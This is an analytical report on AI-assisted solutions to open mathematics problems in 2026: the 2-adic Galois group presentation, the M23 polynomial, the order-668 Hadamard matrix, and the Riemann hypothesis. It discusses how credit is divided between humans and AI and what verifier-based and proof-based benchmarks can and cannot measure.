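The problem, rated a Solid Result, was to find a presentation, by generators and equations, of the absolute Galois group of the 2-adic numbers. In the 2-adic numbers, two numbers are close if their difference is divisible by a high power of 2. Their absolute Galois group is an infinite group that combines the information in the Galois groups of all polynomials with 2-adic coefficients.

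The prompt in Epoch AI's *A Presentation of the Absolute Galois Group of ℚ₂* included a known presentation of part of the group, the part that covers Galois groups whose size is a power of 2. It has three generators, x, y and z, and one equation:

```
x² · y³ · (z⁻¹yz) = 1
```

This is enough to count the ways of enlarging the 2-adic numbers by adding a square root. Each enlargement has two symmetries, one that leaves the root alone and one that swaps it with its negative. Each of x, y and z can be assigned either symmetry, which gives 2 · 2 · 2 = 8 assignments. All eight satisfy the equation, because x occurs twice and y four times, an even number of swaps changes nothing, and z cancels with its inverse. One assignment involves no swaps, and the other seven correspond to the seven enlargements, which come from adding the square root of −1, 2, −2, 5, −5, 10 or −10.

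A presentation of the whole group allows the same kind of count for every finite group. David Roe, who contributed the problem, also wanted such a presentation because number theorists often have to treat the prime 2 separately, while many applications need every prime.

Mathematicians already had a presentation with four generators for every odd prime. In Epoch AI's *The absolute Galois group of Q2*, Roe wrote that the last major work on such presentations dated from the 1980s. He thought the main difficulty was that "the answer is likely to be messy". The known presentation for the prime 3, for example, needs nine auxiliary definitions before its final equation can be written down. Roe did not expect the solution to require major new concepts, which he thought made the problem a good target for AI.

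In June, the verifier tested each of the answers from Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro against a limited list of finite groups and accepted them. Every finite group has a number called its exponent, and repeating any element that many times gets back to the starting point. The exponent of the group with two symmetries, for example, is 2. Roe's write-up gives 85,667,662,080, a multiple of the exponent of every group on the list.

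That number also shows how a wrong answer could pass. Suppose someone took a correct presentation and added the equation

```
σ^85,667,662,080 = 1
```

where σ is the first generator. The new presentation would be wrong, because in the real group no number of repetitions of σ gets back to the start. But the equation is automatically true in every group on the list, so the tests could not detect the mistake. Nobody is likely to add such an equation on purpose, but an answer could contain a subtler error of the same kind. The tests were strong evidence that a model had found something close to the truth, while a proof had to cover all finite groups.

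The proof that followed in July appeared under Roe's and Turturean's names. Epoch's AI label seems fair for the presentation, since two models from different companies each produced one that passed. It is less clear how to divide the credit for the proof.

The models also had some help from the official prompt, which included the partial presentation and recommended the theory of Demushkin groups. The prompt for the hypergraph problem had no comparable advice about method. Still, specialists had known about the theory for decades without completing the solution. Roe attributes this to the tedium of the remaining work, so the result is better evidence of AI's persistence with complicated algebra than of its originality.

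### M23

A typical polynomial of degree 23 has about 2.6 × 10²² symmetries, because every rearrangement of its roots counts as one. The Mathieu group M23 contains only 10,200,960 of these rearrangements. Epoch rated the problem of finding a polynomial whose symmetries form exactly this group as a Major Advance. Huang and colleagues found infinitely many, including one whose coefficients have at most 11 digits, well below Epoch's limit of 99.

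Earlier attempts had come close to a polynomial with rational coefficients, but none produced one. In the 1980s, mathematicians obtained M23 by allowing coefficients that involve √−23 or √−7. Louis Granboulan found another construction in 1996, but it required a rational point on a curve that has none. In 2013, Noam Elkies calculated four polynomials of the right kind, but their coefficients lie in a larger number system.

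Huang and colleagues looked for a family of polynomials whose coefficients depend on a number t. For most values of t, the polynomial has 23 different roots, but at a few values some roots merge. If t moves in a loop around one of these values, the roots return in a different order. The rearrangements from all such loops generate a group, which the team wanted to be M23.

The usual approach, the rigidity method, starts by fixing the number of special values and the type of rearrangement at each. Only finitely many families fit these choices. Symmetries that don't change the rational numbers, such as swapping √−23 with −√−23, can exchange one of these families for another. If only one family fits, the symmetries must keep it the same, so it can be written with rational coefficients. Variants of this method had worked for the other 25 sporadic groups.

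With three special values, every suitable description for M23 leaves at least seven families. When it leaves exactly seven, a loop around one special value swaps eight pairs of roots, and a loop around either of the other two moves all 23 roots in a single cycle. One would expect the symmetries to mix all seven families, so that none could have rational coefficients.

Huang and colleagues calculated the families anyway, using decimal approximations, and then identified the exact numbers they represented. One of the seven turned out to stay fixed, which they called miraculous and have no conceptual explanation for. Substituting rational numbers for t then gave ordinary polynomials, and computer algebra systems confirmed the Galois group exactly, without AI.

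### Credit for M23

The project began at a workshop on AI and number theory at the end of May, and the paper is dated 8 August. The six mathematicians used Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol to search the literature, write code, test hypotheses, rule out other approaches and devise strategies for the computation. They also used the models to check results and proofread, but wrote the text themselves. Anthropic gave each of them a three-month subscription to Claude.

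This list covers most of the work of a research project, but it does not show who suggested calculating the seven families. According to Epoch AI, one team member said people had made "some of the most important decisions". Epoch credited humans in August, citing this statement and the difficulty of separating the human reasoning from the AI's.

Epoch's changelog does not list the problems that received the new "human + AI" label in September, but M23 is very likely one of them. It is the only problem the changelog had recorded as solved by humans, and the team's description of its work closely matches the new category.

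One could reasonably argue against even the label "Human + AI". The calculation depended on an algorithm published in 2014 and a software package from 2019, so mathematicians could perhaps have done it years earlier without AI. But they had no good reason to try, since the answer seemed likely, on theoretical grounds, to be disappointing. AI made it easier to write the code and to discard approaches that led nowhere, which may be why this team completed a calculation that others had not. Nobody can rerun the project without the models to find out. "Human + AI" still seems the best description, because it does not require deciding who had the main idea.

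### The Hadamard matrix of order 668

On 12 August, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a Hadamard matrix of order 668 in a post on X. He credited two other people and Claude, and Nechita reported that he described the project as "weekend fun". The post also included matrices for the other eleven orders below 2,000 for which none was known.

A Hadamard matrix larger than 2 × 2 must have an order divisible by 4, and mathematicians conjecture that one exists for every such order. They have used computers to settle many of the difficult cases. According to Egan and colleagues, the smallest unsettled order was 268 in 1977, 428 after 1985, and later 668. Finding one matrix does not prove the conjecture, but order 668 had become the standard example of how far mathematicians had got.

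Specialists had a plausible way to construct a matrix of order 668. The matrix of order 428 came from four sequences of signs of length 36, known as Turyn-type sequences. Similar sequences of length 56 would have given order 668, but people have found them only up to length 46. The new matrix uses a different pattern, which Egan and colleagues call a Legendre quadruple.

A Legendre quadruple consists of four sequences of +1s and −1s, all of the same length. To test one, shift each sequence by some number of places, moving the signs that fall off the end back to the beginning. Then multiply the shifted sequence by the original, entry by entry, and add up the products. The four totals must sum to −4 for every possible shift. At length 2 there is only one shift to test:

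| Sequence | Shifted by one place | Products | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | +1, +1 | +1, +1 | 2 |
| +1, −1 | −1, +1 | −1, −1 | −2 |
| +1, −1 | −1, +1 | −1, −1 | −2 |
| +1, −1 | −1, +1 | −1, −1 | −2 |
| **Sum** | | | **−4** |

A quadruple of even length m gives a Hadamard matrix of order 4m + 4 if the signs in the border are chosen correctly. The quadruple in the table gives order 12. For order 668, the sequences have length 166, and there are 165 shifts. Shifting by 1 place gives the same total as shifting by 165, 2 the same as 164, and so on, which leaves 83 separate conditions. The team had to choose 664 signs that met all 83 conditions.

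How it did so remains unknown. Egan and colleagues found clues only at larger orders. At five of these, the sequences were so regular that, by their estimate, fewer than one in 10¹⁷ comparable solutions would match them by chance. But the sequences for order 668 look like typical solutions.

Nechita enjoyed the announcement and thought the missing explanation was the only convincing complaint about it. He guessed that the team had combined new ideas with a very strong model, a lot of computing power and software that let the model repeatedly improve its attempts. If he is right, the result depended partly on resources that most mathematicians lack, and Epoch's caveat about conventional computing power could easily apply.

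The matrices have been useful even without an explanation. Egan and colleagues worked out their structure and proved general theorems about the patterns in them. Using these and other methods, they found matrices at 16 more orders below 10,000, and others settled another 22 while the paper was in preparation. Three of those, at orders 2092, 2292 and 2588, also come from Legendre quadruples. Ninety-five orders up to 10,000 remain open, and the smallest is 2396.

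Epoch's AI label for the problem was provisional, but no account of the method was available in October, so Epoch had little basis for revising it. Egan and colleagues name the three people but not Claude when they describe the announcement. Nechita's post opens by saying that "humans have found" the matrix.

The evidence for the AI label is therefore weak. A short post thanking Claude along with two people does not show that Claude worked autonomously, and the search may have depended on a pattern that a person chose. "Human + AI" would be a safer label until the team explains what it did.

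### Compared with the hypergraph solution

| Problem | Known human contribution | What establishes the result | Epoch's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypergraphs | The question, then the conjecture and the 2019 paper as a further goal | GPT-5.4 Pro's proof, which Brian confirmed and Math Inc. partly translated into Lean | AI |
| 2-adic numbers | Advice in the prompt and work on the proof | Roe and Turturean's written proof | AI |
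| M23 | Mathematical decisions throughout the project | An exact calculation by computer algebra | Humans in August, very likely human + AI since September |
| Hadamard matrix of order 668 | Three people took part, but their roles are unclear | Multiplying the rows of the matrix | AI (provisional in August) |

The hypergraph solution is still the best evidence of what a model can do alone, because anyone can read the prompt and see that the first answer contained both the construction and the proof. The 2-adic presentation, a higher-tier problem, may be just as much the work of AI, but its proof came later and involved two mathematicians. M23, two tiers above the hypergraph problem, is the clearest example of joint work.

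This might suggest that AI needs more human help as problems become more important, but four cases are far too few to establish that. The difference may have more to do with what the people working on each problem were trying to do. Barreto and Price were testing what a model could do without help, so they kept their own ideas out of the first prompt. The M23 team wanted to solve the problem and had no reason to withhold their ideas. Models might have been able to do more of the M23 work alone if someone had set up the project as a test.

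The certainty of a result also has little to do with how well people understand it. The order-668 matrix is beyond doubt, although nobody outside the team knows how it was produced. The M23 polynomial is equally certain, and the paper explains every step except why the method succeeded. The hypergraph problem is the least notable of the four, but its solution is one of the most informative because it explains why the new bound matches the old one. Brian found the proof satisfying for that reason.

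The people who use the models matter too. David Turturean obtained AI results on three of the pilot's problems: the algebra problem, the book graphs and the 2-adic numbers. For the first and last, he ran the model in software he had designed himself. Epoch can credit AI in such cases because its label concerns the mathematical ideas, but someone less skilled at running the models might have obtained nothing from them.

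Questions of credit will become more common as mathematicians use AI routinely. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, researchers acknowledged using AI in 25% of mathematics preprints in August 2026, up from 4% in April. In 6% of the August preprints, they said AI had made a substantial contribution to the research. These figures rely on disclosure, so they may understate how much mathematicians use AI. If the trend continues, few problems in the collection will be solved without any help from AI, and the important distinction will be whether a model found the main idea or only saved its users time.

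### The count

When it launched the enlarged collection on 31 July, Epoch AI wrote that AI had solved three problems, but it did not name them. The 2-adic problem must be one, since Epoch had already marked it as solved. The other two could be the hypergraph problem and Bérczi's algebra problem. But Epoch had removed both from the collection it was describing, so it may have been counting two other solutions.

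The Hadamard matrix raised the number of AI solutions to at least four in August. If M23 now has the "human + AI" label and counts as an AI solution, the total is at least five. It is probably higher, because Epoch relabelled "several" problems in September and M23 would be only one of them.

Problems in at least three of the four tiers now have solutions involving AI: a Moderately Interesting problem (the hypergraph problem, since removed), a Solid Result (the 2-adic presentation) and a Major Advance (M23). Epoch's changelog up to 16 September lists no solved problem in the top tier, Breakthrough.

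## What success on computer-checkable problems does and does not measure

A verifier can confirm that an object has the right properties, but not that no such object exists. It can check solutions to the hypergraph problem because the task is to construct larger hypergraphs, which raise the lower bound on H(n). A better upper bound would be a claim about every hypergraph above a certain size, so Epoch could not have asked for one. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the vast majority of open problems require proving a general statement. Epoch's format excludes these, leaving mostly constructions and counterexamples.

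### The Riemann hypothesis

Dan Romik used the Riemann hypothesis to explain this limit in Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary*. Under the hypothesis, every zero of the Riemann zeta function, apart from some trivial ones, has a real part of exactly 1/2. A single nontrivial zero elsewhere would disprove it, and a computer could confirm that zero by following the function's value around a small loop, because the value circles 0 once for each zero inside. A proof has to cover infinitely many zeros, so the collection could have asked for a disproof but not for a proof. Asking for a disproof would probably still have broken Epoch's rule against requesting things that most mathematicians believe do not exist.

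*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, who had announced the Hadamard matrices in August, proved the hypothesis on 20 November 2026 using internal Claude models. The collection could not have included this problem, the most famous that AI has helped to solve, in the form in which it was solved.

Other major results have the same character. On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI released a large batch of results from an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes one of them, a 199-page proof that no zero of the zeta function has a real part above 7/8. Another paper in the release proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The answer to Epoch's withdrawn knot problem might also have been that no algorithm exists, but its verifier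 could only check an answer by running an algorithm.

### New techniques or known ones

Thomas Bloom, another member of the editorial board, considered it a major open question whether AI can develop new techniques. In July he thought AI had so far relied on existing ones, often in creative ways. He compared mathematics to a spiky shape, because specialists have pushed far in separate directions and left gaps between them. AI had proved very good at filling these gaps by connecting known ideas. For example, the disproof of the unit distance conjecture brought class field theory, a deep part of number theory, into combinatorics.

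The October results are not a clear answer to him. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognised a trick of his own in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought could hardly be more different. The trick replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of the long-run behaviour of moving systems. Sauer still called the solutions "deeply creative", and he noted that mathematicians, too, are said to have only a few tricks, which they reuse.

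The zeta function result is similar, and it suggests that a proof can surprise specialists without containing much new technique. Leech and colleagues note that the paper proves a new sieve (a method for estimating how many numbers survive a series of exclusions) but presents its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The mathematician Frank Calegari said no one had imagined proving such a strong result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

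Epoch's format is poorly suited to settling whether a solution is original, since a solver can submit an object without explaining how it was found. The Hadamard matrix of order 668 is the extreme case. Daniel Litt expected that people could judge many solutions only in retrospect, by asking whether a model had done something new or had merely scaled up old ideas or computing power. Experts can at least compare a full proof with earlier work, although Adamczewski and Bloom warn that this takes time. Most of the evidence still suggests that models recombine existing ideas, but that is a weak reason to discount the results, because mathematicians do the same much of the time.

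### The board's forecasts

The board members also made predictions in July:

| Board member | Forecast | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Romik | AI would prove at least one dramatic new result within a year. | Correct by August |
| Romik | For at least a year, AI's breakthroughs would have fairly short proofs and would mostly be counterexamples or rare objects. | Wrong by October |
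| Bloom | Solutions would come in batches with long quiet periods between them, and some would be joint work. | Joint work on M23 followed in August. It is too early to judge the quiet periods. |
| Litt | AI would solve a run of easier problems over months or years, and then there would be a lull. | Too early to judge |

Romik's first forecast came true almost at once. On 1 August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems, including the first construction of a non-sofic group (an infinite group that finite systems of rearrangements cannot approximate). In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) called finding such a group one of the most important unsolved problems in group theory, judging from talks he had attended. Another of the ten concerned the growth of a Ramsey number, which he had not necessarily expected anyone to determine in his lifetime.

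The second forecast also looked good in August, when Gowers observed that counterexamples accounted for almost all of the most famous problems AI had solved. By October, there was the 199-page proof, which was neither short nor a counterexample, and only 78 of the 372 problems in OpenAI's release (21%) involved counterexamples. Romik's forecast of what AI would be unable to do held up for about two months, even though he knew the field and was writing about the near future.

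### Proofs and disproofs of Erdős problems

FrontierMath Erdős, the companion benchmark, avoids the one-sided format by accepting a Lean proof of either a conjecture or its negation. A problem can therefore be solved even if its conjecture is false, and the only impossible problems would be conjectures that Lean's axioms can neither prove nor disprove. Each official attempt is limited to $300 and 72 hours. At the launch in September, GPT-6 Astra had solved two of the 68 problems within these limits, a score of 3%.

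According to Adamczewski and Bloom, three of GPT-6 Astra's five solutions are proofs and two are disproofs, counting the extra attempts. One of the proofs settled the 1962 Erdős–Sós conjecture that a graph with n vertices and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree with k vertices, as long as n is at least k. A tree is a connected graph without cycles. For k = 3, the only tree is two edges that share a vertex, and any graph with more than n/2 edges must contain two such edges.

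The proof is short. Suppose the graph has m edges. For every possible ordering of its vertices, count the edges at the first vertex, and add up the counts. Each edge has two ends, and each end comes first in (n − 1)! orderings, so the total is

2m · (n − 1)!

The model proved by induction that if some tree with k vertices is missing, the total is at most (k − 2) · n!. Dividing both by 2(n − 1)! gives

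m ≤ (k − 2)n/2,

so a graph with more edges must contain the tree. No example could have established this, and Epoch could not have posed the conjecture in Open Problems.

Some disproofs would not have fitted either. Gowers warned that it is hard to say what counts as a counterexample. For example, Ivan Vinogradov proved that every odd number beyond some number N is a sum of three primes. One could call N a counterexample to the claim that infinitely many odd numbers are exceptions, but nobody does, because the work is in proving that every odd number beyond N is such a sum.

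GPT-6 Astra's disproof of Erdős problem 74 illustrates this difficulty. A graph is bipartite if two colours are enough to colour its vertices so that no edge joins two of the same colour. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a graph could be very close to bipartite and still need infinitely many colours. By "very close" they meant that, for any n of its vertices, deleting at most f(n) edges between them leaves a bipartite graph, where f can be any function that grows without limit, however slowly.

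The model found a function f for which no such graph exists, because any graph that meets the condition needs at most three colours. The proof deletes edges in stages, removing longer and longer loops with an odd number of edges, until the remaining graph is bipartite. It then restores the edges stage by stage while keeping the graph coloured with three colours. Adamczewski and Bloom list this as a disproof by counterexample, and f is formally a counterexample, but most of the argument is a theorem about all graphs. If Open Problems had asked for a graph of the suspected kind for this f, the problem would have had no solution.

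The other disproof is closer to a construction. The 16 sums that can be formed from 3, 5, 6 and 7, counting the empty sum as 0, are all different. Erdős asked in 1931 whether the largest of n numbers with this property must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The fraction is 7/16 for this set, slightly smaller than the 8/16 for 1, 2, 4 and 8. GPT-6 Astra proved that the fraction can be as small as one likes. No single set can prove that, and the model's argument does not establish how large n must be to reach a given fraction, so a verifier with a time limit would have had little to check.

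In September, Epoch AI concluded that AI breakthroughs on problems of this calibre were "real but still fairly uncommon". Bloom had estimated that AI had solved only three to five comparable Erdős problems before the benchmark began. Epoch AI reported that by the end of October, 17 of the benchmark's 68 problems had solutions, many of them from OpenAI's release. That is a quarter of the list in about two months. It is consistent with the 3% score, which counts only what one model can both solve and write in Lean for $300, while the 17 include solutions found by any method on any budget.

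### Unpublished problems with known proofs

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, has people grade AI-written proofs. Its contributors supply problems from their own research that they have solved but never published. An AI that fails to solve one has therefore missed a proof that exists, but solving one adds little new to mathematics.

For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) selected ten problems with proofs of at most eight pages. They discarded two candidates that AI systems had traced back to existing results, and kept only problems that several models had failed to solve in preliminary tests. They ran four systems without human help and asked 30 experts to grade the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. Two more had a solution that might work after substantial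 repairs, and no system made much progress on the last problem, from metric geometry.

The referees noticed things about the solutions that no verifier could have detected. One system solved a problem about random processes with a new approach that impressed them. Three systems solved a problem in discrete geometry by adapting a proof that the problem's contributor had already published for a similar result. Several of these solutions copied the contributor's terminology and even his labels without citing him. The systems also tended to explain routine steps at length and pass quickly over the hardest ones.

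The results improved by October, when First Proof (2026) tested a third batch with proofs of up to 12 pages:

| System | Correct in second batch (cost) | Correct in third batch (cost) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model alone | 5 of 10 ($117) | 7 of 10 ($36) |
| ProofCouncil, academic software built around OpenAI's model | 7 of 10 ($3,200) | 9 of 10 ($1,888) |

Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, gave the second-batch scores as ranges, four to five and six to seven, because some solutions were borderline. The batches also contain different problems, so the increase is only a rough measure of progress. Still, at least one system solved each problem in the third batch, which suggests that short proofs of this kind no longer distinguish the strongest systems very well. A system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 solved none of them.

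### Counting famous problems afterwards

Binder took a third approach, and counted which well-known problems had fallen. He used an index of the mathematical literature to rank open problems by how often the titles and abstracts of papers mention them:

| Rank | Resolved from 1975 to 2025 | Resolved from May to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 5 |
| 11–30 | 10 | 4 |
| 31–100 | 39 | 23 |
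| 101–300 | 123 | 63 |

The last column includes 32 of the top 100 problems, more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a full year was four. Historically, about 1% of the top 300 problems were resolved per year, but almost a third were resolved in roughly six months.

Binder also found that explicit counterexamples make up a fifth of the AI results in the top 300, compared with a quarter of the problems people resolved over the previous decade. Disproofs of every kind account for about a third in both groups. The 21% figure for OpenAI's release is close to Binder's fifth but does not independently confirm it, because his count includes results from that release.

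A ranking by mentions favours problems with a large literature, so the little-known hypergraph problem would rank far below the top 300. The count also leaves out how many attempts failed and what they cost, and AI companies may have spent the most on the most famous problems. These are good reasons not to treat a third as AI's chance of solving a typical open problem. They do not explain away the increase, since mathematicians had also given famous problems the most attention.

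### Bias and the denominator

Epoch cautioned that its sample might be biased because AI might be unusually good at problems with checkable answers. Gowers's observation in August made this more plausible. Binder's larger sample is fairly strong evidence against the simplest version of the worry, since AI does not rely on counterexamples more than people do.

It does not remove the worry entirely. Many problems in the collection ask for objects that mathematicians expected to exist, such as the M23 polynomial or a better hypergraph. Binder did not report constructions of this kind separately, so AI could still have an advantage on them. The collection's coverage is also limited. Bloom wrote that solving every problem in the collection would put AI at or beyond the frontier for a certain type of question, but would not make AI superhuman in every part of research.

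Epoch AI had hoped that the collection would supply a denominator for AI's successes. Understanding AI, a newsletter, carried the view in August that it was the clearest one available, and noted that the three problems AI had solved were among the less interesting. Since then, several others have appeared:

| List | Solved | Main difficulty in interpreting the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Open Problems, 50 problems | 3 by the end of July | An estimated 10–40% have no solution that the verifier could accept. |
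| FrontierMath Erdős, 68 problems | 2 in GPT-6 Astra's official run, 17 by anyone by the end of October | The official run also tests skill in Lean. |
| First Proof's third batch, 10 problems | All 10 by at least one system | The problems are few and have short proofs. |
| OpenAI's October release, about 4,000 problems | 372 in whole or in part | OpenAI chose the problems and ran its own unreleased model. |
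| Binder's top 100 | 32 in about six months | Nobody knows how many attempts failed. |

The success rates of AI on mathematical problems range from 3% to 100%, depending on who chose the problems, how much the solver could spend, and whether a partial answer was enough or a proof in Lean was required. OpenAI's rate is 9%, or about 6% counting only the problems that Leech and colleagues describe as fully solved.

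Unlike most of these lists, Epoch's collection consists of problems that mathematicians rated before anyone solved them, and its lower tiers include questions too obscure for a ranking of famous problems. The share of its problems that AI solves is therefore a useful measure of how often AI can produce an object that specialists have asked for, but measuring how often AI can prove a theorem requires the other lists.
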